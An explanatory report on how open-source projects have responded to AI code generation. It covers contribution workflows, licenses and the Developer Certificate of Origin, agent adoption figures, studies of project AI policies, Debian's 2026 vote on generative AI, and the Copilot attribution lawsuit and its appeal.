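# Attitudes toward AI in open-source software communities and their consequences

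## How open-source projects work and what code-generating models changed

Open-source software is software whose license lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The Linux kernel, the Python programming language and the Firefox browser are examples. The older term "free software" covers nearly the same set of programs but puts more emphasis on users' freedom. Volunteers and company employees write most open-source software together, in public, and businesses depend on it. The French news article *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits dans deux tiers* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports that 98% of commercial codebases contain open-source components.

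Since 2021, companies have offered AI models that write code, which they trained in large part on code that open-source developers had published. Since 2025, programs that run on these models have also been sending code to open-source projects, often faster than the people who run the projects can read it. Some projects have banned such code, others welcome it, and many accept it on conditions. Their disagreements depend on how a project accepts changes, what its license requires, and what contributors promise when they submit code.

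### How a change enters a project

A small open-source library might contain a few hundred lines of code that convert written dates, such as "3 March 2024", into a form a computer can calculate with. Its author keeps the files in a repository, a folder with a complete history of changes, on a hosting site. The largest such site is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If a stranger notices that the library wrongly rejects 29 February 2000, she can copy the repository, fix the bug and save the fix as a commit, a recorded change with a short message. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to add her commit to the original. The site shows the lines she removed and added, and usually runs the project's automated tests on the result.

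A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, then has to review the pull request. He checks that the library still rejects 29 February 1900, a date that did not exist, that programs relying on the old behaviour will not break, and that the fix suits the rest of the code. He may ask for corrections, and a large change can go through many rounds of them. He then either merges the pull request, which makes the fix part of the official version, or closes it. Linux kernel developers follow the same steps by email. The stranger may never come back after the merge, so if her fix is faulty, the project has to deal with it.

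Few people can do this reading. According to Actu Alt Plus, Census III, a study of the most widely used open-source components, found that in 64% of the projects, four or fewer developers account for 80% of the commits. That figure covers commits, not reviews, but the people who know a piece of code well enough to judge a change to it are mostly those who wrote it.

The people who review contributions are often unpaid. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning written for the ACM, a professional society for computing, that AI coding tools add review work while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep. *Who pays for the next pull request review?* (Robertson, 2026) points to two exceptions: the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, and Debian LTS, which keeps older releases of the Debian operating system secure. It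 urges organisations to include review in their open-source budgets.

The arrangement worked because everyone took for granted three things, which Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, spell out: a patch has a human author who understands it, someone can vouch for where it came from, and the contributor's effort justifies the reviewer's attention. The third mattered a great deal because a person who had spent a weekend on a patch had shown that she was serious, and a maintainer who spent an hour correcting it could hope to gain a colleague.

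### What licenses require

If a company takes the date library, adds support for the Japanese calendar and sells it as part of a payroll program, its obligations depend on the license the library's author chose.

A company that uses code under a permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, has few obligations. It must keep the author's copyright notice and the license text with the copies it distributes, but it may keep its additions secret, along with any larger program that contains the code. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, carries the MIT license, so the internet company Cloudflare could have made its own version whenever it wanted, a point Bleasel (2026) repeats in *The value of open source*.

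A copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. If the date library is under the GPL, the best-known copyleft license, the company's customers are entitled to the source code of the Japanese additions and, on the usual reading, of the whole payroll program, because the library and the program form one work. The LGPL, a milder variant, covers the library and the company's changes to it but lets the rest of the payroll program stay closed as long as customers can swap in their own version of the library. These duties apply only when a company distributes the program, so a company that runs it only on its own machines has no such obligations under the GPL.

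In all of these cases the author keeps the copyright. The license gives permission on certain conditions, and someone who ignores them has no permission. Even the MIT license requires copies to include the copyright and license notice, a requirement that became important once models could reproduce code without it.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

A license is valid only if the person who granted it had the right to do so. The maintainer of the date library cannot know whether the stranger wrote her fix or copied it from her employer's private code, so he has to take her word. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, using a standard statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Nearly all projects under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the kernel, require it, according to the foundation's *Developer Certificate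 of Origin (DCO)*.

She gives her word by adding one line to the commit message: "Signed-off-by:", then her name and email address. With that line she certifies that at least one of three clauses is true, without having to specify which:

- (a) she created the contribution in whole or in part and has the right to submit it under the project's license;
- (b) it builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, is under a suitable open-source license, and that license lets her submit it with modifications;
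- (c) another person who had certified one of these clauses gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

Under clause (d), the contributor accepts that the record of her contribution, including her name, is public and permanent. Only clause (b) is qualified by the phrase about the best of her knowledge, so that qualification doesn't apply to what she certifies in clause (a).

The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) came out of a lawsuit in the early 2000s, in which SCO Group claimed that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. The kernel's maintainers wanted a documented chain linking each patch to a person who had answered for it. The DCO is a one-way statement by the contributor, and the Linux Foundation stresses that it is neither a contract nor a license. The project receives the same rights in the contribution that it grants to everyone else. Software can check that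 the sign-off line is present before a merge, but no software checks whether the statement is true. The value of a sign-off therefore depends on the person making it, and developers now dispute whether anyone can honestly sign off code that a model wrote.

### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and the AI company OpenAI introduced in 2021, was the first code-generating tool to reach a wide public. As a programmer typed in a text editor, a language model trained on public code suggested the rest of the line or a whole function, which the programmer could accept with a keystroke or ignore. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, programmers could also describe what they wanted in a chat window and paste the answer into their files. With both tools, a person inserted each piece of code and had at least a chance to read it.

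Coding agents, which spread in the first half of 2025, do not need a person at that point. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools until it reaches a goal. The surrounding program sends the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as searching the files or running the tests. The program carries out the action, asking the user's permission first if she has set it to do so, and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. Given the report about 29 February, an agent would find the faulty function, edit it, run the tests, read the failures, edit again, and commit the result. Some agents also open the pull request, and the user may have approved every step or none.

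*AIDev*, a dataset of agent activity on GitHub, records nearly a million pull requests by agents in 2025, across more than a hundred thousand repositories. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which draws on it, describes a shift from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review. In open-source projects, those reviewers are the maintainers. A pull request that used to take a stranger some hours may now take a sentence of instructions, but reviewing it takes the maintainer about as long as before.

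### How many projects use agents

Autocomplete leaves no mark in the finished code, but agents often leave traces, which researchers count to estimate adoption. A trace may be a line in the commit message that names the agent as co-author, a pull request from the agent's own account, or a file of instructions for agents in the project's repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

The longest series of estimates comes from one research group. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) contains the first estimate, *Agentic Much?* extends it, and *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to projects less than a year old. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a separate census that counts only instruction files. It covers every active GitHub repository in thirteen languages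 with at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

| Date | Projects in the sample | Share with agent traces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | GitHub projects | 15–19% | *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 GitHub projects | 22–29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Early April 2026 | Nearly the same projects | 26–33% | Robbes and colleagues |
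| Early April 2026 | 12,794 projects created after August 2025 | 72–76% | Robbes and colleagues |
| End of May 2026 | Update of the February estimate | 32–38% | Robbes and colleagues |
| 16 October 2026 | 22,854 popular repositories, instruction files only | 26% | Zarzycki |

The right-hand columns include every project with at least one trace of an agent, so they show the share of projects that have used agents and imply little about how much of the code agents wrote. Among the projects that used agents, 41% of the new ones and 21% of the older ones had visible agent involvement in more than a fifth of their commits. The new projects are also unusual because very many of them are themselves tools for AI agents, as Robbes and colleagues point out. The communities that argue about AI policy are mostly older.

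Undercounting is probably the larger error, since users can switch the traces off and agents differ in whether they leave any by default. In Zarzycki's census, 88% of the projects with instruction files and at least one visibly AI-assisted commit among their latest hundred had a mark from Claude Code. Such counts may reflect that product's default settings as much as anything else. Instruction files are better evidence in one respect, because someone with authority over the project had to accept them. They are most common among the 89 most-starred repositories, where 60% have one, compared with 23% in the census's lowest tier.

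Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). EconoTimes adds that the report's totals generally include private repositories. Amplifying (2026), a tracker of coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests around the start of December and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8%. The sample is large enough that chance cannot explain the gap between the two figures. Private company code, which doesn't depend on volunteers agreeing to review it, may account for some of the gap, and agent use that leaves no visible sign in public projects may account for some of the rest. Because the sample counted only visible signs, 17.8% is best read as a minimum for open source.

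### Source and destination

Public open-source repositories are therefore both a main source of the code that models learn from and the place where much of the models' output ends up. For example, a company may train a model on the date library, along with millions of other files. Someone then asks the model for a function that reads dates, gets one that closely resembles the library's, and submits it to another project under another license. The function comes without a copyright notice, and the maintainer there has no way to see where it came from. Once he merges it, it is public code again and can be used to train the next model.

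Developers may object to how code-generating models are trained without objecting to their output, or the reverse. Some mind that companies used their work without asking or giving credit. A group of coders sued over Copilot with this complaint and lost on appeal in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*). Others never minded the training but are tired of reading the generated contributions their projects receive.

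AI developers also publish some models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output), whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. Many open-source developers object to calling these models "open source" because they believe that downloadable parameters alone fall short of what the term means for software.

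### What "attitude" covers

Reports that open source is for or against AI tend to conflate individuals' opinions, maintainers' actions and projects' formal rules. The kind of evidence differs for each.

In a survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), which hosts widely used server software such as Kubernetes, over half of respondents wanted contributors always to disclose AI assistance, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases.

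The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers, and about one in five contributors said they never disclose their use of AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help vet contributions, while about a quarter said they have no check for AI-assisted code. Because these answers are self-reported, the real rate of undisclosed use could well be higher.

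Formal rules are the easiest of the three to count because they are written down, but the counts disagree. In the Linux Foundation survey, about a third of projects had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions and one in ten had a ban, so over 40% had some kind of rule. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found an AI policy for contributors in 245, or 12%. The survey is small, and its respondents may come from better-organised projects. The search covered particular files and keywords, so it would miss a rule on a project's website or one set by its parent foundation. The 12% is more reliable because it counts actual documents, but it is probably too low.

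The same search found agent configuration files in 775 of the 2,000 repositories. Even if every project with a policy were among them, there would still be 530 set up for coding agents where the researchers found no rule on whether contributors may use such agents.

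## What communities decided: policies counted and Debian's vote

Most projects with a written rule on AI-generated contributions accept AI-generated code. Hora and colleagues read 281 AI contribution policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage the use of AI in code, while 14.9% forbid it. Debian's developers, who voted on eight rival texts in August 2026, also chose to permit it. Unlike a count of policies, their ballots show how many people inside a permissive project would have preferred another rule.

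### What the written policies allow

Hora and colleagues began with the 2,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They looked for AI rules in three places and found them in 245 repositories: 228 had rules in general contribution guidelines, 34 in instruction files for coding agents, and 33 in files devoted to AI policy. Some repositories had rules in more than one place. The researchers read each candidate by hand because a keyword search also catches projects that merely build AI products. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, the Apache Software Foundation and the programming language Zig.

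The three researchers divided the 281 policies among themselves and recorded whether each one forbade, permitted or encouraged AI for code, for communication, and for bug and security reports. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies on six points and agreed on 162 of 180 labels (90%). That figure combines all six points, so it does not show how often they disagreed about permission. But a flat ban leaves little room for disagreement, so the number of bans is probably among the more reliable results.

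For code, 214 policies permit AI, 20 encourage it, 42 forbid it and 5 give no guidance. Permission usually comes with conditions. About two-thirds of all the policies require a person to be closely involved, for example by testing the change and being able to explain it. Projects that permit AI can still have very different expectations. The developers of rust-analyzer, a tool for programmers who use the Rust language, require a human to understand what the AI produced, whereas the maintainers of the browser extension Gemini Voyager tell contributors they need not understand every line.

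Maintainers are stricter about communication than about code. Of the 281 policies, 78 (27.8%) forbid AI-written comments, discussion or reviews, nearly twice as many as forbid AI-written code, and only 39 permit them. Only 119 policies mention communication at all, so about two-thirds of those that do are against AI. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database program, may hide a comment without notice if they believe AI wrote it. Policies on bug and security reports are split almost evenly, with 44 permitting AI and 41 forbidding it. Only 15 projects forbid AI for every kind of contribution, among them yt-dlp, a popular program for downloading videos.

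Two other studies found larger shares of restrictive policies. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined the 1,000 most popular repositories and found 118 policies, of which 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) of Peking University sorted 67 projects by the reasoning behind their rules. They classed 14 (20.9%) as prohibitionist because those projects hold that AI-generated material should not enter review at all. Another 40 (59.7%) admit it under rules written specifically for AI. The remaining 13 (19.4%) apply the same quality standards to every contribution, whatever tool produced it.

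| Source | What it counted | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 118 policies from 1,000 popular repositories | 78% allow AI | 22% discourage AI |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 policies from 2,000 popular repositories and 36 well-known projects | 83.3% permit or encourage AI code | 14.9% forbid AI code |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 prominent projects with AI rules | 79.1% admit AI contributions | 20.9% prohibitionist |

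Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not moving toward restriction. The two figures are hard to compare because both the sample and the categories changed. The earlier group of "discouraged" policies included that of Mastodon, a social network whose developers wrote that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted work, which is not a ban. The positive categories changed even more. Hora and Robbes counted 51% of policies as welcoming AI, and the later study counted only 7.1% as encouraging it. Maintainers could not plausibly have changed their minds that much within a few months, so most of the drop must come from how the researchers defined the categories. In both studies a large majority of policies are permissive, but the figures can't show whether that share is rising or falling.

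Yang and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate how common each kind of policy is, and their method is poorly suited to it. They found 37 projects by screening 800 heavily starred repositories, then found 30 more by following links from those projects' policies and discussions. This makes projects whose rules are cited by others easier to find, and a striking ban may be cited more often than a routine permission. The split between permissive and restrictive projects is also not strict, since 43% of the 40 projects that admit AI under special rules exclude something outright, such as pull requests generated entirely by a model.

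### What the counts leave out

The 83.3% figure covers only projects that have a policy, and most popular repositories have none. The 42 bans would equal 2.1% of the 2,000 repositories, but the true share is lower because some bans, including Zig's, came from the 36 additions. Only about a tenth of the 2,000 have policies that permit AI. Where a project has no rule, a maintainer who dislikes generated code can still close the pull request.

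Popular projects are also unusual. The median repository with a policy had 27,200 stars and 328 contributors, whereas many open-source projects have a single author and few outside contributors who would need rules. Some of the most popular repositories are AI tools, whose maintainers would find it awkward to refuse AI. Goose is one, and its maintainers tell contributors that it would be odd if they had not used a coding agent. Such projects raise the share of permissive policies. Restricting the sample to GitHub also raises it if projects that reject AI are more likely to leave the site. Zig's developers, for example, now keep their code on Codeberg, a non-profit alternative.

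Hand-collected lists also have gaps. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, grew from 32 organisations to more than 80 as readers sent in examples, and its compiler says it is incomplete. Of these, 72 had a formal policy, and most of those policies permitted AI. RedMonk found that bans first clustered in low-level system software, such as the operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD, then spread to desktop programs, such as the image editor GIMP, and to game engines. Open Source Says No (2026), a website that tracks bans, listed 22 projects on 11 November, about half as many as Hora and colleagues found.

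Any count also goes out of date quickly. Hora and colleagues traced the history of 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. Some projects have tightened their policies and others have relaxed them. The study lists Meilisearch, a search engine that can be built into other programs, as requiring contributors to disclose AI use. By 11 November, Open Source Says No had recorded that its maintainers would no longer consider any AI-generated content from outsiders. The maintainers of NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, replaced their ban with guidance for agents.

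A policy records what the people in charge of a project decided, and other contributors may disagree. Yang and colleagues describe how a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, submitted a 19,000-line change that he had generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. A count of policies would not show this disagreement, whatever the project eventually decides.

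### What developers tell surveys

The largest recent measure of opinion is the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which received 30,903 responses. Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about using AI tools in their work, 62% were favourable, 15% neutral and 21.5% unfavourable. Among people who use AI every day, 71% were favourable (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026).

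These respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part. This could bias the favourable share in either direction. The share would be too low if developers who now ask chatbots their questions no longer see the invitation, and too high if sceptics skip a survey with a long section on AI.

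A more serious limit is that the question concerned the respondent's own work. A programmer may enjoy using an agent and still resent reading what other people's agents produce, perhaps because that output is harder to check. Nearly half of respondents (48%) said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Someone who asks an agent for a function knows what it should do and can try it at once, but a maintainer who receives it from a stranger must first work out what it is for.

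Surveys of open-source contributors are more relevant but much smaller. The CNCF received 133 responses covering nearly 100 projects. Fewer than 4% of respondents said their project prohibits AI, about a third said it generally allows AI, and roughly two-thirds said it had no official policy or that they knew of none. A solid majority of the maintainers put AI-generated contributions through their usual review. The respondents work mostly on server infrastructure, where company employees do much of the work, so volunteer projects may not share their relaxed view.

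*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) draws on a survey of people who write open-source software for quantum computing. By 26 October, 715 of the 917 people who had answered the question on AI said they used it for quantum tasks, which suggests that AI use is common even in a small, specialised field. Only ten maintainers answered the questions for maintainers, too few to support a percentage. Six of them used AI in their work, and five had a policy on AI contributions.

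None of these surveys asked contributors to choose between possible rules for their own project. Debian's developers faced that choice.

### Eight proposals at Debian

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs made by outside projects, which Debian's members call upstreams. The members turn these programs into installable packages, and they also write Debian's own tools, website and documentation. The dispute concerned this work by the members, and none of the proposals would have removed an upstream program because its authors used AI.

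Debian settles some questions by a General Resolution, a vote open to all its official developers, who numbered 1,045. In February, Lucas Nussbaum (2026) circulated a draft that allowed AI-assisted contributions with conditions. He borrowed from the policies of the Linux Foundation, the Fedora operating system and the plotting library Matplotlib, and disclosed that an AI tool had improved his wording and suggested one of the clauses. Formal discussion began on 23 July, and there were eight proposals by the time voting opened on 15 August. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) contains their full text.

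Two of the proposals would have kept AI output out of Debian. Proposal A, by Matthias Geiger, would have barred contributions written with the use or assistance of large language models, including documentation and translations. It would have added the ban to the Social Contract, the founding document that sets out Debian's commitments to its users and to free software. Proposal G, "Debian is created by humans", would have barred AI output but let developers use the models in other ways. For example, a developer could have asked a model why a package failed to build and written the repair herself, but could not have submitted a repair the model wrote. Under Proposal A, even asking the question would probably have counted as assistance.

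Under Proposal C, "Reject LLMs as far as practical", Debian would have asked contributors to avoid language models but would not have forbidden generated code. Developers would have had to write all messages to other people without AI and disclose any use of AI in Debian work. Individual maintainers could have imposed complete bans of their own. Breaking these rules would have counted as a breach of the code of conduct.

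Nussbaum's text became Proposal B. Its seconders included Stefano Zacchiroli, who later published the study of 281 policies with two other researchers. The proposal allowed contributions written partly or entirely by a model if the contributor understood them, took responsibility for them and checked that any third-party code in them was properly licensed. Contributors were also to disclose substantial AI use and discuss bulk changes in advance. Proposal D was similar, but its preamble declined to endorse AI tools and described a ban as unenforceable. It required contributors to sign and submit their work themselves rather than have an agent do it.

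The last three proposals created no special conditions for accepting AI-assisted work. Proposal H, by Holger Levsen, was a position statement against language models on climate grounds that encouraged contributors to avoid them where practical. Proposal F encouraged the same for a wider range of reasons and added that maintainers could still refuse AI-assisted contributions. Proposal E, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorsed nor prohibited the tools and held AI-assisted work to the same standards as all other work.

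At Debian, seconding a proposal helps put it on the ballot and does not necessarily mean the seconder prefers it. Nussbaum seconded Proposal E, which later defeated his own. Russ Allbery seconded Proposals D, F and G, which together covered allowing, discouraging and barring AI output.

### How the ballots produced a winner

Debian uses the Condorcet method, in which voters rank the options and the count compares them two at a time. A developer who ranked G first, F second and E third added one vote to G against F, one to G against E and one to F against E. An option that beats every other option wins. If developers had instead voted for a single favourite among the eight proposals, those who wanted to permit AI might have split their votes among several texts and let an unpopular option win.

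The ballot also included "none of the above", and each proposal first had to pass two tests against it. At least 49 voters had to prefer the proposal to "none of the above", a threshold that rises with the square root of the number of developers. All eight proposals met this threshold. More voters also had to rank the proposal above "none of the above" than below it. Proposal A would have amended the Social Contract, so three voters had to rank it above "none of the above" for every one who ranked it below.

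| Proposal | Ranked above / below "none of the above" | Votes against Proposal E, head to head |
|---|---|---|
| E: Responsible Use of Generative AI | 281 / 126 | winner |
| B: Allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions | 267 / 139 | lost 148 to 203 |
| F: A cautious approach to generative AI | 276 / 133 | lost 130 to 210 |
| D: Accept AI contributions for Debian-specific work | 259 / 146 | lost 115 to 232 |
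| H: Avoid LLMs on climate grounds | 225 / 176 | lost 154 to 244 |
| G: Debian is created by humans | 213 / 192 | lost 139 to 251 |
| C: Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176 / 230 | lost 127 to 272 |
| A: Ban via the Social Contract | 144 / 257 | lost 115 to 287 |

Of the 401 developers who expressed a preference between Proposal A's ban and "none of the above", 144 preferred the ban. It needed about 300 under the three-to-one rule, and would also have failed under a simple majority. Proposal C failed at the same stage.

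Proposal E then beat every other option. Its closest contest was against Proposal B, which it beat by 203 votes to 148. The Condorcet method may not produce a clear order when the contests form a circle, with one option beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. That did not happen here, and the remaining proposals ranked in the order shown in the table. B beat F by only 178 votes to 173, so developers were almost evenly divided between allowing AI under stated conditions and discouraging it without binding rules.

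A narrow majority of developers, 213 to 192, preferred Proposal G, a ban on AI output, to "none of the above", which meant adopting nothing. But the ban lost to Proposal E by 139 to 251, and it also lost to B, F, D and H. A yes-or-no referendum on Proposal G alone might well have passed it, and counts like those in the policy studies would then have included Debian among the projects that forbid AI-generated code.

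Opposition was still considerable. Of the developers who ranked the winning text and the outright ban differently, 287 preferred the winning text, but 115, or nearly three in ten, preferred even the ban. The pairwise comparison with the most voters included 409 people, or 39% of the developers, and the secretary's count does not show what the others thought.

A ranking also does not translate directly into an opinion about AI. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, the long-standing Debian developer Hertzog (2026) wrote that he would make AI disappear if he had a magic wand. But he found his ballot hard to fill in, because he also wanted a result that would not divide the project, deter newcomers or prove hard to stand by in the long term. A voter with such concerns may rank a moderate text above one that better expresses their views. The tally may therefore understate how many Debian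 developers dislike AI, though it reliably records what they were prepared to adopt.

### What the winning text requires

Debian adopted Proposal E as a statement of its current position, which it can revise without another vote. The developers took no position on whether copyright protects AI output or whether that output derives from the code a model trained on. Under the proposal, contributors are responsible for everything they submit. They should understand, review and test AI output, correct it where necessary, and leave out material whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify.

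Under the resolution, contributors should also not pass confidential material, such as reports of security flaws that are not yet public, to outside AI services unless Debian has explicitly authorised it. Anyone who plans automated changes across many packages should discuss them first, and a human must remain accountable for what the automation does. Debian already expected contributors to discuss large-scale changes first, and the resolution applies that expectation to AI.

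Debian only encourages disclosure, which makes it more lenient on this point than nearly half of the projects that Hora and colleagues studied. Proposal B would have asked contributors to disclose whenever a tool had produced or substantially assisted a significant part of their work. The vote does not show that developers rejected that rule in particular, because the two proposals also differed in tone. B opened with a list of concerns about AI, while E stressed that the tools can save volunteers time. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that reviewers must still judge a change from the changed lines alone.

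The winning text also omits Proposal F's assurance that maintainers may refuse AI-assisted contributions. The resolution neither permits nor forbids rejecting a patch because a model wrote it, and any disagreement over the patch goes through Debian's existing procedures for disputes between developers.

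## Training on public code: consent, attribution and the Copilot lawsuit

Debian's developers did not settle whether model output derives from training code. By the time they voted, the programmers who sued over Copilot had been litigating a related question in American courts for nearly four years. They objected that Copilot could reproduce their open-source code for other people without naming them as its authors.

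Open-source licenses allow copying on condition that copies carry the copyright notice and the license text. Critics argue that models sometimes reproduce licensed code without giving users the notice, and that whoever runs the model has therefore broken either the license or a law that protects such notices.

The duty to keep the notice is the firmest part. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, as saying that nearly every license, from MIT to the GPL, is unambiguous about it. But the MIT license requires the notice only in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. If a model reproduces the line of the date library that tests whether a year is a leap year, the author has little ground to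 object, because there are few ways to write that line and copyright does not protect the rule behind it. The author would have a stronger claim if the model reproduced two hundred lines of the library's parser, including the author's own odd variable names.

How often models reproduce code at that length is less clear. Within weeks of Copilot's launch in 2021, users showed it reproducing a famous function from Quake III Arena, a game whose code is under the GPL, including the original programmers' comments. GitHub's own study that year found 41 clear cases of copying in about 450,000 suggestions to its employees, so copying was rare in ordinary use. Most of the copied passages already appeared in many public files, often without their license notices.

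The programmers later supplied examples of their own, which the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes. One programmer, Doe 2, typed the first few lines of a GPL-licensed function, and Copilot returned the rest with only cosmetic differences. Doe 5 entered one complete software test and the name of the next, and Copilot wrote out the second test verbatim. These examples show that the model could reproduce a particular person's code. GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI objected that no ordinary user would type such prompts, which is a fair point about how often this would happen.

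None of the four steps concerns consent to training. The law firm Skadden (2023) explained that the programmers could not argue that using their code as training data was itself an infringement, because an open-source license already lets anyone use the code for any purpose. A developer who never imagined that use may still feel wronged, but the license gives little support to that complaint. One counterargument, which the lawsuit never tested, is that the permission is conditional, so a company that ignores the conditions has no permission to copy the code at all, even for training.

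### The campaigns before the lawsuit

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, raised these questions first. In July 2021 it called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust", partly because Copilot ran only inside Microsoft's editors, which the FSF does not regard as free software. It also offered to pay for papers on the legal questions, including whether training on public code was fair use (copying that US copyright law allows without permission) and whether Copilot's output could violate the GPL. The FSF published five of the papers in 2022, and they informed the debate but had no legal force.

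The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a non-profit that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft licenses, stopped using GitHub for its own projects in June 2022, shortly after GitHub began charging for Copilot. It urged other developers to leave too, and said it would take on no new member project without a long-term plan to leave GitHub. It also complained that GitHub had not answered its questions, including why Microsoft had trained Copilot on open-source code but not on the code of Windows and Office, if training on any code was lawful.

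There is little evidence that the campaign led many projects to leave GitHub, which is still the world's largest host of open-source software, according to the appeals court's opinion in the programmers' case, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Miller, 2026). Some well-known projects have left, but for mixed reasons. When Zig's developers moved to Codeberg in 2025, they complained about both GitHub's promotion of AI and the decline of its automation service.

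### From the first complaint to the appeal

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2022) filed the first complaint on 3 November 2022 and a second, for two more programmers, a week later. The lawyers warned that AI could become another way for a privileged few to profit from the work of many. Their clients sued anonymously under the name Doe and sought to represent other GitHub users in the same position.

The programmers never alleged copyright infringement, as the law firm BakerHostetler points out in *The Copilot litigation*, although the case is often described as a copyright suit. Fair use is a defence to infringement, so the case was never likely to settle whether training on open-source code is fair use. The programmers relied mainly on Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. Section 1202 forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information,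 such as an author's name, a copyright notice or license terms, and distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. Either act breaks the law only if the person has reason to know that it will help or hide an infringement.

The DMCA allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proof of financial loss. The first complaint assumed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one unlawful output and counted three violations for each, for a total of $9 billion at the $2,500 minimum. People who give their code away would find it hard to prove a financial loss on that scale.

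In May 2023, district court judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims and ruled that the programmers could not seek damages because none had shown Copilot reproducing their own code. They could still seek an order against future copying. After they added the examples described above, Tigar allowed Does 1, 2 and 5 to seek damages in a January 2024 ruling. The companies had argued that these programmers manufactured their injury by typing in their own code, but Tigar answered that people can suffer a real injury even if they bring it on themselves.

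In the same order, the judge dismissed the DMCA claim, ruling that Section 1202 applied only to identical copies. The programmers had weakened their claim by writing that Copilot's output is often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification". He dismissed the claim again in June 2024, this time with prejudice.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Removing copyright information (DMCA) | Tigar dismissed it in 2024; the appeals court agreed in September 2026 |
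| Breach of contract: violating open-source licenses | Before the district court |
| Breach of contract: selling licensed materials | Before the district court |
| Interference with business relations, unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence | Tigar dismissed them in January 2024 because copyright law displaces them |
| Fraud, privacy and others | Tigar dismissed them in May 2023 |

In September 2024 Tigar let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was over, because other district courts had read Section 1202 differently (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders*, 2024). The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, including California. According to the law firm Venable (2024), the court was to decide whether Section 1202 imposes an "identicality requirement", meaning that a copy without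 its notice must be identical to the original before anyone is liable.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

A three-judge panel heard the case in February 2026 and ruled on 16 September. The judges first agreed that the programmers had standing, meaning the right to bring the claim, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution.

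The programmers lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". Someone who copies a file from the date library and deletes the notice at the top has removed copyright information. Writing a new file that closely resembles the library's may infringe the author's copyright, but if the new file never had a notice, none was removed. Miller put Copilot in the second category. He wrote that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained the information.

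Section 1202 punishes the act of removing a notice, and copyright law already covers unlicensed copying. The panel declined to turn "run-of-the-mill" infringement claims into DMCA claims, which is a reasonable reading of the statute's wording. The distinction may still look artificial to the date library's developer, who loses the credit either way, since the model took in code with a notice and gave out nearly the same code without one.

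The programmers also argued that the companies removed notices while preparing the code for training. This theory might have fitted the statute better, since preparing training data involves copying existing files. The panel refused to consider it because the programmers had not properly raised it. Their complaint, the judges wrote, "is not about training. It just isn't." Other programmers could still bring that claim, but they would need evidence that a company had deleted notices.

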